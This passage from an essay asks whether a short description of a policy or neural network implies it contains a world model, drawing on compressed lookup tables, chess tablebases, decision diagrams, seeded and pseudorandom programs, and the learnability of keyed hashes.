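Cross notes that the result also holds for a series of separate environments, such as ever larger grids. On an n-by-n grid, the robot that always goes north succeeds for one in every 2(n + 1) pairs of start and goal, which is one in 22 on a 10-by-10 grid and about one in 2,000 on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. Adding a finite table of moves makes almost no difference on a large enough grid, but the robot that subtracts coordinates succeeds for every pair on a grid of any size.

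The rest of the proof concerns the structure of the remaining policies. If only one action applied to infinitely many inputs, the policy would be a table, with that action as the default and every exception listed. A policy that isn't a table must therefore have at least two actions that each apply to infinitely many inputs. An automaton with finitely many states can assign the same action to infinitely many inputs only if its path through the states can loop. So it must have at least two loops, leading to different actions. Cross interprets these loops as a sign that the policy uses patterns shared by many inputs instead of treating each input separately.

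This theorem derives structure from behaviour, but the structure is slight. One automaton in the post has two loops of the required kind, yet it tracks only the last character of its input, taking one action if that character is 0 and another if it is 1. Cross writes that loops are "a long way from" what would make a policy an agent, and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might allow a proof that a policy contains a world model. In practice, there is also no finite number of tests that can establish how fast performance grows in the long run, because a long enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in any finite environment.

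### What can remain when there is no table

Saying that a program is not a table with a row for every input is a much weaker claim than saying that it contains a model. Programs that are not such tables include one that always gives the same answer, one that follows the left wall of a maze, one that tries every possible answer until one passes a check, and one that uses a table in which many inputs share a row.

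In the hybrid programs discussed in response to Harwood's post, many inputs share one row of a table. His example is a program that finds the last digit of a whole number and looks up that digit's square. It works for every whole number with a table of only ten rows. Harwood counts it as actually computing the function, because finding the last digit captures something important about it. He also agreed with a commenter that ruling out a table anywhere inside a program requires counting the different outputs, not the inputs. This program has only ten different outputs, however many inputs someone tests.

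Block's conversation machine allows similar shortcuts. McDermott imagines a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A strict table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program that stores the name in memory needs only one. Block thought that such tricks might shrink his machine to a physically possible size without making it any more intelligent. McDermott replies that nobody has found a list of tricks that comes close to doing this, and that anyone who seriously tried to shrink the table would end up doing AI research.

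These cases support the idea of a spectrum between tables and algorithms. One commenter on Harwood's post went further, writing that for most practical purposes, calculating a function just is a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood objected that two programs can agree on every input in one environment and give different answers in another, so knowing how a program produces its answers helps to predict what it will do. This seems right, but such predictions require knowing more than that the program is not a table. The same commenter argued that "what specific algorithm" a program uses almost always matters more than whether it is a table. The specific algorithm is also the better guide to whether a program contains a model. The last-digit program, for example, captures a real fact about its function but has no internal states that track anything in the world.

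A program that certainly contains a model may not contain the expected one. Block objected to a proposed requirement that a machine's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He described a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and so types whatever that person would type. Its storage need not grow as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. The computer has an extremely detailed model of a body, even if the judge's questions are about another subject, such as the weather.

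## Tables that become short by exploiting regularities

The row-by-row bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* applies to tables that store a codeword for every input and another for its output. A commenter on the post asked about a table whose index first goes through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. Computer scientists have used hashing to build tables far smaller than the bound and have made others even smaller by exploiting patterns in the answers, and some of these tables contain nothing like a model.

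### Storing answers without the questions

A retrieval structure returns the right value for every key (input) in a fixed set without storing the keys. For any other input it may return anything. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (Dillinger, Hübschle-Schneider and colleagues, 2021) explains that each value is spread over several places because two keys would sometimes land on the same place if a hash function gave each key only one. The hash function instead assigns a group of one-bit cells to each key, and the key's value is 1 if an odd number of those cells contain a 1, and 0 otherwise.

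Suppose keys A, B and C have the values 1, 0 and 1, and the table has three one-bit cells. The hash function assigns cells 1 and 2 to A, cells 2 and 3 to B, and only cell 3 to C. Each key's value is the XOR of its cells. Cell 3 must then contain 1 for C to be 1, cell 2 must contain 1 for B to be 0, and cell 1 must contain 0 for A to be 1. The three bits now store all three values. A fourth key assigned to cells 1 and 3 will also return 1, even though nobody chose a value for it.

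For a million keys, the builder solves a million such equations. If there are as many cells as keys and each key is assigned a random set of cells, a solution exists with probability about 0.289 (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *Learned Static Function Data Structures*), so a few attempts with different hash functions are usually enough. But reading a value would then involve about half of all the cells, so practical designs confine each key to a short window of neighbouring cells, for example 64, and move keys that don't fit into a second, smaller structure. *Ribbon* (Dietzfelbinger, Dillinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the extra space well below 1% this way. *Constant-Time Retrieval with O(log m) Extra Bits* (Dietzfelbinger and Walzer, 2019) uses a different design and reports 0.24% extra space in a test with ten million keys.

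For a million keys, half with the value 0 and half with the value 1, the row-by-row bound gives about 21 bits (log₂ 2,000,000) for each key and two for each value, or about 23 million bits in total. A retrieval structure needs little more than one million bits because it gives up the ability to tell a stored key from any other input. The saving doesn't depend on any pattern in the values, which could be the results of a million coin tosses.

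*The Bloomier Filter*, by Chazelle, Kilian and colleagues, describes a table that recovers most of the ability to detect inputs outside the stored set. Its cells have more bits than the values need, and each lookup mixes in a random pattern derived from the input. An input outside the set therefore produces random bits, which rarely match the code for any value, so the filter usually reports that the input is not stored. With two possible values and ten-bit cells, about one outside input in 500 is wrongly given a value.

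Under Harwood's test, a mechanism is a lookup table if an inspector can point to a row for every input. A retrieval structure can fail this test even though it consists entirely of stored answers. In the three-cell example, B shares cell 2 with A and cell 3 with C, so no cell belongs to B alone. Each weight in a neural network also contributes to many answers, so a lack of identifiable rows is poor evidence that the network hasn't memorised its answers.

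The counting argument still holds. If the values have no pattern, n values of v bits each take at least nv bits in any format. Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2025) prove in *Static Retrieval Revisited* that fast structures for longer values must use noticeably more than this, but that the excess nearly disappears when the structure shares its memory with other data of similar size. Even at the minimum, the training text of the eight-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would not fit in the model. Storing only the next token for each stretch of text, without the stretches themselves or any compression, takes about 2.7 × 10^12 bits, or 21 times the size of the model.

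### Chess endings at a third of a bit each

Patterns in the answers can shrink a table to less than one bit per input. The simplest pattern is that some answers are more common than others. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a list of web addresses in which 95% are good, 4% are AI-generated junk and 1% are phishing sites. Giving the common label a very short code can shorten the table to an average of 0.32 bits per address.

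Chess endgame tables have richer patterns. They list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. The most popular format, Syzygy, records whether the player to move wins, draws or loses, and how far away the next capture or pawn move is. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, counts 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions and gives the size of the tables as 18.4 terabytes. That works out at

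$$\frac{18.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{4.238 \times 10^{14} \text{ positions}} \approx 0.35 \text{ bits per position}.$$

Under the row-by-row bound, the inputs alone would take nearly 50 bits each, which is more than 140 times as much.

In *Question to syzygy author*, a forum discussion with hgm and mcostalba, the format's designer, syzygy, explains how the compression works. The values form a long list, cut into blocks. Inside a block, each symbol stands for either a single value or a pair of other symbols, which may themselves stand for pairs, so one symbol can represent up to 256 values. The format then applies a Huffman code to the symbols. Since a codeword has at least one bit, a block of 32 bytes (256 bits) can hold up to 65,536 values. Only tables that consist almost entirely of wins or draws reach this maximum, but such tables are common.

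To look up a position, the program does the following:

1. It converts the position into an index number, which is the position's place in the list.
2. It finds a nearby block in a small directory, then steps forwards or backwards, counting the values in each block, until it reaches the right one.
3. It decodes the symbols in that block one by one, counting the values each represents, until it reaches the symbol that covers the wanted place.
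4. It splits that symbol into its two parts, keeps the part that covers the wanted place, and repeats this until a single value is left.

Apart from the numbering of positions, these steps don't depend on chess and would work equally well on a list of rainy and dry days. An inspector can still find the place that belongs to each position, so this part of Syzygy is a lookup table by Harwood's test, even though it takes only a third of a bit per row. Its size depends on how repetitive the results are. Endings with six pieces against a bare king take up only 1% of the seven-piece set because their outcomes are fairly obvious and compress well.

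A complete Syzygy lookup reads the table and also searches through captures, as Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues point out in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*. Where a capture is possible, the table can therefore often store a value other than the true result, chosen because it compresses well. The search represents the board and works out how each capture would change it, so it is a small model-like component attached to a very large table.

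Tables can be compact without this component. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables that the chess site offers for some eight-piece endings. They cover about 5.0 × 10^14 positions in 63 tebibytes, or 1.1 bits per position, using a general-purpose compressor. A lookup starts with a guess about which side is winning, computes an index, finds the block and unpacks just enough of it to read the value. If the guess was wrong, a second lookup follows. These tables store a different measure of distance from Syzygy's, for a different set of positions, so the gap between their 1.1 bits and Syzygy's 0.35 doesn't show how much Syzygy saves by searching.

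### A predictor with a list of corrections

Hermann and colleagues' "learned static function" combines a table with a small machine-learning model. The model assigns a probability to each possible value of a key, and a retrieval structure stores only the bits needed to get from this prediction to the true value. Together, the model and the corrections form a two-part code that can answer queries without unpacking the whole dataset. On a collection of web addresses labelled as good or phishing in roughly equal numbers, the method took 0.053 bits per address, while a compressed table without a predictor would need at least 0.99. Hermann and colleagues expect chess endgame tables to be learnable too, though a good version would have to account for the game's symmetries.

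The mechanism combines a table with a predictor, but the predictor need not be much of a model. It may rely on clues such as misspelled names, which correlate with phishing but don't represent what a phishing site does. It also doesn't have to work on addresses outside the stored set, so overfitting is useful here. Hermann and colleagues note that for small and medium datasets, a simple model or rule of thumb usually gives the smallest total size, even when a deep network would need fewer corrections. A better predictor that takes an extra million bits and saves a tenth of a bit per key reduces the total only above ten million keys. Below that number, pressure for a short description favours the cruder rule with more exceptions.

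### Merging identical sub-tables

Syzygy compresses its stored list, so the program has to decompress the part around each value it reads, whereas the shortened form of a binary decision diagram is itself the procedure that runs. The diagram starts as a full table of answers for every string of n bits, drawn as a tree. The top node tests the first bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Each branch leads to a node that tests the second bit, and so on down to 2^n answers at the bottom. The part of the tree below each node is a sub-table with the answers for every combination of the remaining bits. Wherever two sub-tables are identical, the construction keeps one and redirects the other's incoming branch to it. If both branches of a node now lead to the same place, the construction removes that node as well.

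Suppose the task is to tell whether a string of 20 bits has odd parity, meaning that it contains an odd number of 1s. The full table has 1,048,576 entries. After two bits, the tree has four nodes, for the beginnings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The sub-tables below 00 and 11 are identical because both beginnings contain an even number of 1s, and those below 01 and 10 are identical because both contain an odd number. The same thing happens at every later level, so merging identical sub-tables leaves one node for the first bit and two for each of the other 19, or 39 in total.

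At each of those levels, one node means "even so far" and the other means "odd so far", so the machine keeps a running parity by moving between them as it reads the string. The merging procedure only compared sub-tables, with no built-in notion of parity. This is the best case for Altair's expectation that the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the policy, because removing duplicates has turned a million stored answers into a state that tracks a property of the input.

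The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a general result from the 1950s, explains why merging produces states. It concerns finite automata that accept or reject strings. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same answer after either of them. The theorem states that a finite automaton can do the task if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes of beginnings, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class. Its states therefore preserve all and only the differences in the past that could still affect the answer.

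These states hold only the information needed to answer the question. The parity machine doesn't record how many 1s it has seen or where they were, because it can determine parity without that information. A model-like mechanism needs states that serve many different queries, and to get such states, the table must contain answers to many different queries.

### Where merging does not find the rule

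How much a diagram shrinks can depend on the order in which it reads the bits. A diagram that checks whether two ten-bit numbers are equal has 30 nodes if it alternates between them, reading the first bit of each, then the second bit of each, and so on. It only has to keep track of whether the numbers have matched so far and the value of any bit not yet compared. If it reads all of one number first, it has 3,069 nodes, because it needs a separate state for each of the 1,024 values that number could have.

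For multiplication, no order works well. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that in any such diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, the number of nodes grows exponentially with n. Yet long multiplication is a short program. It can reread digits and write down intermediate results, whereas the diagram reads each bit once and must keep everything it needs in its current state. Merging identical sub-tables therefore misses some of the regularities that a short program can use.

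Chess endings seem to have many such regularities. Gomboc and colleagues compressed the win, draw and loss results for all endings with three to five pieces using several methods:

| Method | Size (MiB) | Mean time per lookup (microseconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed files | 113,121 | 1,216 |
| Learned decision trees with merged branches | 1,377 | 1,338 |
| Decision diagrams | 786 | 1,493 |
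| Patterns with wildcards | 637 | 3,405 |
| Syzygy | 378 | 15,855 |

The decision diagrams are 144 times smaller than the uncompressed files, but that ratio overstates the benefit of merging. The uncompressed files set aside four bits for every possible pattern of input bits, and over 90% of those patterns are impossible positions or mirror images of others. Leaving them out would by itself make the files more than ten times smaller. At 786 mebibytes, the diagrams are also still far larger than a program that generates the same results by working backwards from checkmate.

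The unused patterns also affect what the states mean. Gomboc and colleagues fill them with whatever answers allow more merging. Finding the best filling is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known, so they use rules that make one improvement at a time. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees a single smallest set of states only when every input has a definite answer. When some inputs don't, different fillings can produce equally small machines with different states. A network's training data also leaves the answers to most inputs unspecified, so even if training found the smallest possible mechanism, the data might not determine its internal states.

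### A program unrolled into a table

Merging can turn a table into a machine with states. McDermott goes in the opposite direction, starting with a program that accurately models a person's mind and turning it into Block's conversation machine. The imaginary person is called Aunt Bertha. Her program is a loop that reads the judge's message, works out a reply using a knowledge base (a store of facts and beliefs), updates the knowledge base, and starts again. Compilers often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means replacing some of the repetitions with extra copies of the instructions. McDermott unrolls this one completely:

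1. After the instruction that reads the message, add a separate branch for each message the judge could type, of which there are about 10^367.
2. Within each branch the message is known, so do all the calculations for the reply in advance, including any random choices, and leave only an instruction to print the result.
3. Repeat this for the next message within every branch, until each branch has used up the hour allowed for the test.
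4. Rearrange the branches into one long list, in which each entry gives everything the judge has typed so far and the reply to print.

The list is Block's table. Every step preserves the program's behaviour and is automatic, so nobody has to think up the replies. The steps gradually eliminate the knowledge base. At first, the program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, as a fact. As the branches multiply, "Herb" becomes part of the printed reply in a huge number of them. By the end, the replies reflect every effect the fact could have had on the conversation, so the program no longer needs to store it.

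McDermott asks at which step the program stops being intelligent. He finds no plausible candidate and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table. He assumes that a computer program could model a mind, leaving conscious experience aside. He also excludes tables that people produce by acting out every conversation, because those would merely pass on the actors' thoughts.

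He also argues that the tree of possible conversations doesn't determine a mechanism. The tree has about 10^17,500 nodes, but fewer than 60,000 bits can specify the current one. A diagram of the tree shows which node follows which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next. The machine might search a list, or its bits might encode facts about Herb and the weather and change as the conversation goes on.

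McDermott's unrolling suggests that tables and programs are two ends of one range, which gives some support to inferring a model from shortness. If a running mechanism is far too small to hold the unrolled version of a program, it can't be at the table end. But turning a table back into a program takes more than merging identical parts. A decision diagram would still need a separate state for every name the judge might give, because the sub-tables differ wherever the name comes up later, whereas a program stores the name. Tables can also shrink without becoming more like the program, as retrieval structures do when they drop their keys.

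Tables and models are distinct even though no single step in the range separates them, just as a heap of sand differs from a single grain even though no particular grain's removal stops it being a heap. In McDermott's account, the knowledge base exists at the start and is gone at the end. Someone who wanted to change Herb's name to Frank could change one fact in the original program, and every reply that depends on it would change too, but in the table they would have to find and edit a vast number of separate entries. The original program could also carry on talking after the hour is up, while the table would have run out of replies. McDermott accepts that the table has a shorter lifespan and doesn't think this makes it less intelligent, and he may be right, but the two still work differently.

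Changing one stored item is also a useful test for compressed tables. Flipping a cell in a retrieval structure changes the answers for an arbitrary group of keys. Altering one of Syzygy's shared symbols changes the results of positions that may have nothing in common except a similar run of wins and draws around them in the list. Switching the parity machine from "even so far" to "odd so far" reverses its answer for every continuation, just as an extra 1 in the string would. All three save space by letting many answers share stored bits, but the sharing follows the structure of the task only in the parity machine. We can't tell from the number of bits saved which kind of sharing produced the saving.

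McDermott's table has a very short description for its size, because a decoder that could do the unrolling would need only Aunt Bertha's program and the time limit. As with the grid robot's stored moves, only the decoder would use the model, not the finished table.

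## Programs whose content comes from a random seed

Before training, even a very large network has a short description. Suppose it has a billion random weights of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits in all. A random number generator produced them from a 64-bit number called the seed, and running the same initialisation program with the same seed gives exactly the same weights. The program and the seed fit into a few kilobytes.

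This network has learned nothing and predicts no better than chance, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that a network must contain a model if its description is short for how well it performs. But its short description doesn't come from any regularity one could find in the weights. A compressor without the seed could remove only the bits that the number format wastes, leaving about 10.5 bits per weight.

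A seeded program is a short program that generates large, random-looking content from a short seed. The untrained network is an example, but it does nothing useful. A seeded program that gets its answers right would be a more serious problem for the inference from a short description to a model-like mechanism.

### How a short key produces random-looking answers

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes how the machine-learning library JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A program that stretches a short seed into a longer output is a pseudorandom generator if no fast test can tell that output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.

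A pseudorandom function gives a random-looking answer to any input on request, so nobody has to produce the answers in order. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, a memo that became a journal article in 1986, showed how to build one. Writing down a truly random function from k-bit strings to k-bit strings takes k·2^k bits, which is about 4 × 10^40 bits for k = 128. Their substitute needs only a 128-bit key and a generator that turns 128 bits into 256:

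1. Feed the key into the generator and split the output into a left half and a right half.
2. Read the first bit of the input. Keep the left half if it is 0 and the right half if it is 1.
3. Feed that half into the generator and choose again, using the next bit of the input.
4. After the last bit, return the half that is left.

Each bit of the input picks a branch in a binary tree that has one leaf for every input. If the inputs had only three bits, 010 would mean left, right, left. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, but the program computes only the strings along the input's path and stores none of the answers.

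The proof that these answers look random compares a series of trees. In the first tree, only the key is truly random. In the next, the two strings below the key are truly random, and the generator produces everything further down. The truly random level moves down one step at a time until all the leaves are truly random. If a fast test could distinguish the first tree from the last, it could also distinguish some pair of neighbouring trees. Neighbouring trees differ only in whether the strings at one level come from the generator or from coin tosses, so the test could be used to distinguish the generator's output from truly random strings, which is assumed to be impossible for any fast test.

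Goldreich and colleagues also describe the test as an exam. The examinee is an algorithm that queries the function on inputs it chooses, then picks a new input and receives either the function's output or a random string. If the function is pseudorandom, no fast algorithm can identify which it received noticeably more often than half the time. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, quotes an early version of this challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers.

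All this holds only while the key is secret, because anyone who has the key can reproduce every answer. An inspector who can read the program can find the key in it, and so could learn how the program works, which testing from outside would not reveal.

The guarantee also rests on the assumption that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but for a typical output it is infeasible to find any input that produces it. Bogdanov and Rosen state the theorem that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a key to fit any set of observed answers, so pseudorandom functions could not exist. In practice, people rely on particular ciphers that have survived many attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a language model found an improved attack on a shortened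 version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) notes that the attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and that the model found no attack on the full version.

### A task whose answers are a hash

A pseudorandom function with a fixed key, or keyed hash, can define a task in which the input is any 128-bit string and the correct answer is the first bit of its hash. A program containing the key and the hashing steps takes a few kilobytes and gets every answer right. A table of the answers would take 2^128 bits, so the program can't be a table. Whether the program contains a model depends on where the correct answers come from.

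In one case, something in the world runs the hash. Bogdanov and Rosen give the example of message authentication, in which Alice attaches a hash to each message and Bob, who has the same key, recomputes it to check that the message came from her. Suppose a network predicts Alice's hashes by running the same steps with the same key. Its intermediate strings match those in Alice's computer and change when those do. The network can also predict the hash of any message and recognise a forgery. It therefore meets the definition of a model-like mechanism, although it models Alice's hashing program, not Alice or the subject of her messages. Inferring a model from the short description is correct for this network.

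Only the other case, in which the hash has nothing to do with the subject, would defeat the inference from a short description to a model-like mechanism. Suppose someone enters the names of 1,000 mushrooms into a keyed hash, and the first bit of each result happens to be 1 for exactly the poisonous ones. A program that outputs this bit is short, perfectly accurate and free of stored answers, but nothing in it corresponds to a mushroom or a toxin.

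### How many tables a seed can reach

The reply is that such a coincidence is astronomically unlikely. There are 2^1000 possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, but a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 of them. If a generator's outputs behave like coin tosses, the chance that any of its seeds of n bits reproduces a given list of N bits is at most

$$2^{n} \times 2^{-N} = 2^{-(N-n)}.$$

This probability is 2^−936, or about 1 in 10^282, for the mushrooms, and about 1 in 10^5941 for the 19,800 bits of moves in the grid robot's table.

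The calculation counts all possible lists, but it doesn't assume that the facts about mushrooms are random. A series of 1,000 coin tosses has the same chance of matching any particular list, however orderly. The calculation does require that nobody chose the generator with the list in mind.

Even the best of all 2^64 seeds would probably get only about 640 of the 1,000 mushrooms right, compared with 500 for a typical seed. It would do no better than chance on mushrooms outside the list. A seed that got all 1,000 right would have to be about 1,000 bits long, as long as the list itself, and would be the list in another form.

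Accuracy can be misleading if most of the answers are the same. If only 50 of the mushrooms are poisonous, a program that calls all of them edible is right 95% of the time. A code that exploits this imbalance needs about 286 bits for the whole list, so a seed of roughly that length would be enough for a generator whose output bits have the same imbalance. The relevant N is therefore the number of bits needed to encode the answers after accounting for such simple patterns.

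So short, accurate programs without a model are logically possible, just as Block's conversation machine is. But a lucky seed is no longer a serious explanation once a program's correct answers contain many more bits than its description. This does not rule out other short programs without a model, such as the wall-following rule for mazes.

### A dictionary of random numbers

Some compression methods store seeds for trained networks. The random number generator in these methods works like a dictionary that the sender and receiver already share, so it adds nothing to the length of the description. The learned content lies in the choice of entries rather than in the generator, and specifying that choice takes bits.

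*SeedLM* (Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) divides the weights of a trained language model into blocks of eight. For each block, it tries all 65,535 non-zero 16-bit seeds. Each seed generates three columns of eight random numbers, and the method looks for the three coefficients that bring a weighted sum of the columns closest to the real weights. It then stores the seed and coefficients that give the smallest error. Each block takes 16 bits for the seed, 12 for the coefficients and 4 for a shared scale, for a total of 32 bits, or four per weight.

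For a billion weights, this comes to four billion bits. Half of them are seeds, which hold information about the trained weights because the method picks each one to fit a particular block. The random numbers themselves hold no information about the weights. The generator that produces them has so few states that a complete list of the states, about 130 kilobytes long, could replace it.

SeedLM compresses about as well as good rounding methods. On the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) from 5.5 to 5.7, while AWQ, a rounding method, reached 5.8 at the same size. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more bits to the blocks where errors do the most harm. It matches the paper's own implementation of SeedLM with 3.75 to 3.88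 bits per weight, which is still far longer in total than a single seed for the whole network.

Ren and colleagues also note that changing one bit of a seed alters several weights at once. Their method groups weights into blocks by the estimated size of their inputs, so weights that share a seed need not have related functions in the network.

A different method uses one seed for the whole network and doesn't search for it. *Kilobyte Models* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses a 64-bit seed to generate the network's random starting weights and a set of random directions in which the weights can move. Training adjusts only how far the weights move in each direction. With 4,096 directions and four bits for each distance, a network with 105,866 weights takes 2,060 bytes and classifies 98.6% of the MNIST test digits correctly. With ordinary training, the same network scores 99.0%. Rounding its weights to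 four bits each lowers the score to 98.7% and reduces its size to 52,965 bytes.

The seed accounts for eight of the 2,060 bytes. Setting all the distances to zero leaves the untrained network, so everything the network learned is in the distances. With only 1,024 directions, accuracy falls to 96.4%. The method doesn't yet work for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

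This code is too short to contain a table of the training labels. Listing the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images without exploiting any pattern would take about 199,000 bits, while the whole network takes 16,480. Only the bits for the learned distances matter in this comparison, so the conclusion would be the same if the random directions came from a published book of random numbers.

### Masks on random networks

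Training can also leave the random weights unchanged and only select which ones to keep. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes the best-known result, which Ramanujan and colleagues published in 2020. They found that a large image classifier with random weights contained a subnetwork that performed as well as a smaller, fully trained one on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their method gives each weight a score and runs the network using only the highest-scoring weights. Training changes only the scores.

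The final network consists of numbers from a random seed, which makes it look like a seeded program that performs well. But the decoder also needs the mask, the list of which weights to keep. If a share p of the weights remains, a mask with no further pattern takes

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per weight, which is one bit if half of them remain and about 0.47 if a tenth do.

*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove et al., 2026) improved the method by removing the need to choose in advance how many weights to keep in each layer. It adds a second set of scores that belong to no weights and keeps the top half of the combined set, so the number of real weights kept can vary. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, the resulting network kept 18.7% of its random weights and classified 82.7% of the test images correctly. A random mask that kept 10%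 of the weights scored 8.9%, about what guessing would give.

This network has 334,336 weights, so its mask takes up to about 232,000 bits. The labels of the 5,000 training images would fit into 16,600 bits, so the mask could hold them 14 times over. Only the accuracy on new images shows that the network did more than memorise. Counting just the seed would have made the description seem too short to hold the labels.

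*LotteryCodec* (2025) summarises proofs that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network, including later proofs that greatly reduced the size required. The same random network could therefore be used to recognise clothes or translate French, depending on which subnetwork the mask selects. Random weights also don't prevent a network from having a model, because if the target network uses a model-like mechanism, the subnetwork that approximates it may well use one too.

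### Whether training could find a hash

A network can carry out this kind of computation. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) describes a transformer that simulates the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator. But networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This method is much less likely to be able to discover a keyed hash from examples.

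A set of 148 one-bit answers is almost always enough to determine a 128-bit key. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so the chance that any wrong key still fits after 148 answers is about one in a million. But no fast method can find the right key. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that anyone with a fast learning algorithm could use it to break the hash. They would train it on some of the answers and ask it to predict another. If it were right much more than half the time, that would show that the answers weren't random, and by definition no fast test can show this for a pseudorandom function. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits this observation to Leslie Valiant in 1984. The argument applies to any fast algorithm, including gradient descent.

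Even two-layer networks can have this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a proof by Klivans and Sherstov that small networks of on-off units can contain the decryption step of a cipher. So if certain problems about grids of points in high dimensions are hard, no fast algorithm can learn every such network from examples. The result makes no assumptions about the data, so it doesn't imply that practical networks are unlearnable.

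Gradient descent also has trouble with much simpler rules, such as the parity of a chosen set of bits. Ordinary algebra can recover the set from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the input. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) study networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added to each step. Such networks can compute the parity of m bits with just m + 1 hidden units. They score the trained network on a scale where 0 means no relation to the correct answer and −1 is perfect. They prove that for large m, the score almost certainly stays within e^(−m/18) of 0 unless the number of steps grows exponentially with m.

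Training fails because, for nearly all settings of the weights, changing them slightly barely affects how well the output matches the parity. The gradient (the direction of improvement) is then so small that the noise swamps it, and the weights drift at random. The constants in the proof are loose, so with ordinary settings it covers only parities of many hundreds of bits, but in experiments training fails on much shorter ones.

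Other setups can avoid this limitation. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with small batches can learn parities quickly from carefully designed starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir call such networks contrived, because the design makes them carry out the algebraic method. Such a design would not help with a pseudorandom function unless it already contained information about the key.

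Transformers have, however, learned to predict several weak random number generators. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), they learned generators that multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus of up to 2^32. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, tried a harder family, which scrambles the bits of each number before outputting them. Their networks succeeded with moduli up to 2^22, even for constants that had not appeared in training. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training within their budget worked only if they started from a network trained on a smaller modulus.

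To predict the next output with 90% accuracy, the networks needed a number of earlier outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus, which is 1,024 for a modulus of 2^22. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, belongs to the same family and has a modulus of 2^128. If the trend continued that far, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs, even though this generator is not designed to resist codebreakers.

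Tao and Barkeshli also found hints of how the networks predict the generator's outputs. Accuracy jumps when the number of outputs seen reaches a power of two, which suggests that the networks exploit patterns that repeat at those intervals. The networks' internal codes also group numbers whose bits are rotations of each other, and rotation is one of the generator's scrambling steps. The networks thus seem to have learned part of the generator's structure, but they may not run its program.

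Networks have succeeded against real ciphers only when the cipher was much weaker than normal. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that networks could detect patterns in 13 rounds of the cipher SIMON, whose full version has at least 32.

An ordinary training run is therefore very unlikely to produce a network that computes a strong keyed hash. This conclusion applies only when the weights are known to come from such a run, because someone who already has the key could write the hash into a network's weights by hand, however hard it is to learn.

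## Short codes that take long to run, and complexity with a time limit

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, and training took thousands of hours on specialised chips. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can carry out the training. The rules, that program and a random seed are enough to rebuild the weights, provided the computations always run in the same order. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore perhaps a few kilobytes. Unlike the prequential code for a language model, this code needs no data, because the training program generates its own games.

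Such a code reveals almost nothing about the network. Changing the number of training steps in the program from a million to zero gives a description of the untrained network that is only about 20 bits shorter. The trained network plays very well and the untrained one plays no better than chance, but their descriptions differ mainly in how long they take to run. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) argue that Kolmogorov complexity is an inadequate foundation for a theory of efficient learning, partly because it ignores running time.

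Without a time limit, a decoder could go through every possible setting of a network's weights in numerical order and print the first one that reaches some standard of play in a fixed set of test games. A billion 16-bit weights have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so nobody could ever run this decoder, but its program is short. The same method works for any property that a program can test. If a program can recognise networks that store their moves in a table, the first such network also has a short description. A low K(w) is therefore compatible with almost any mechanism.

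### Programs that try every answer

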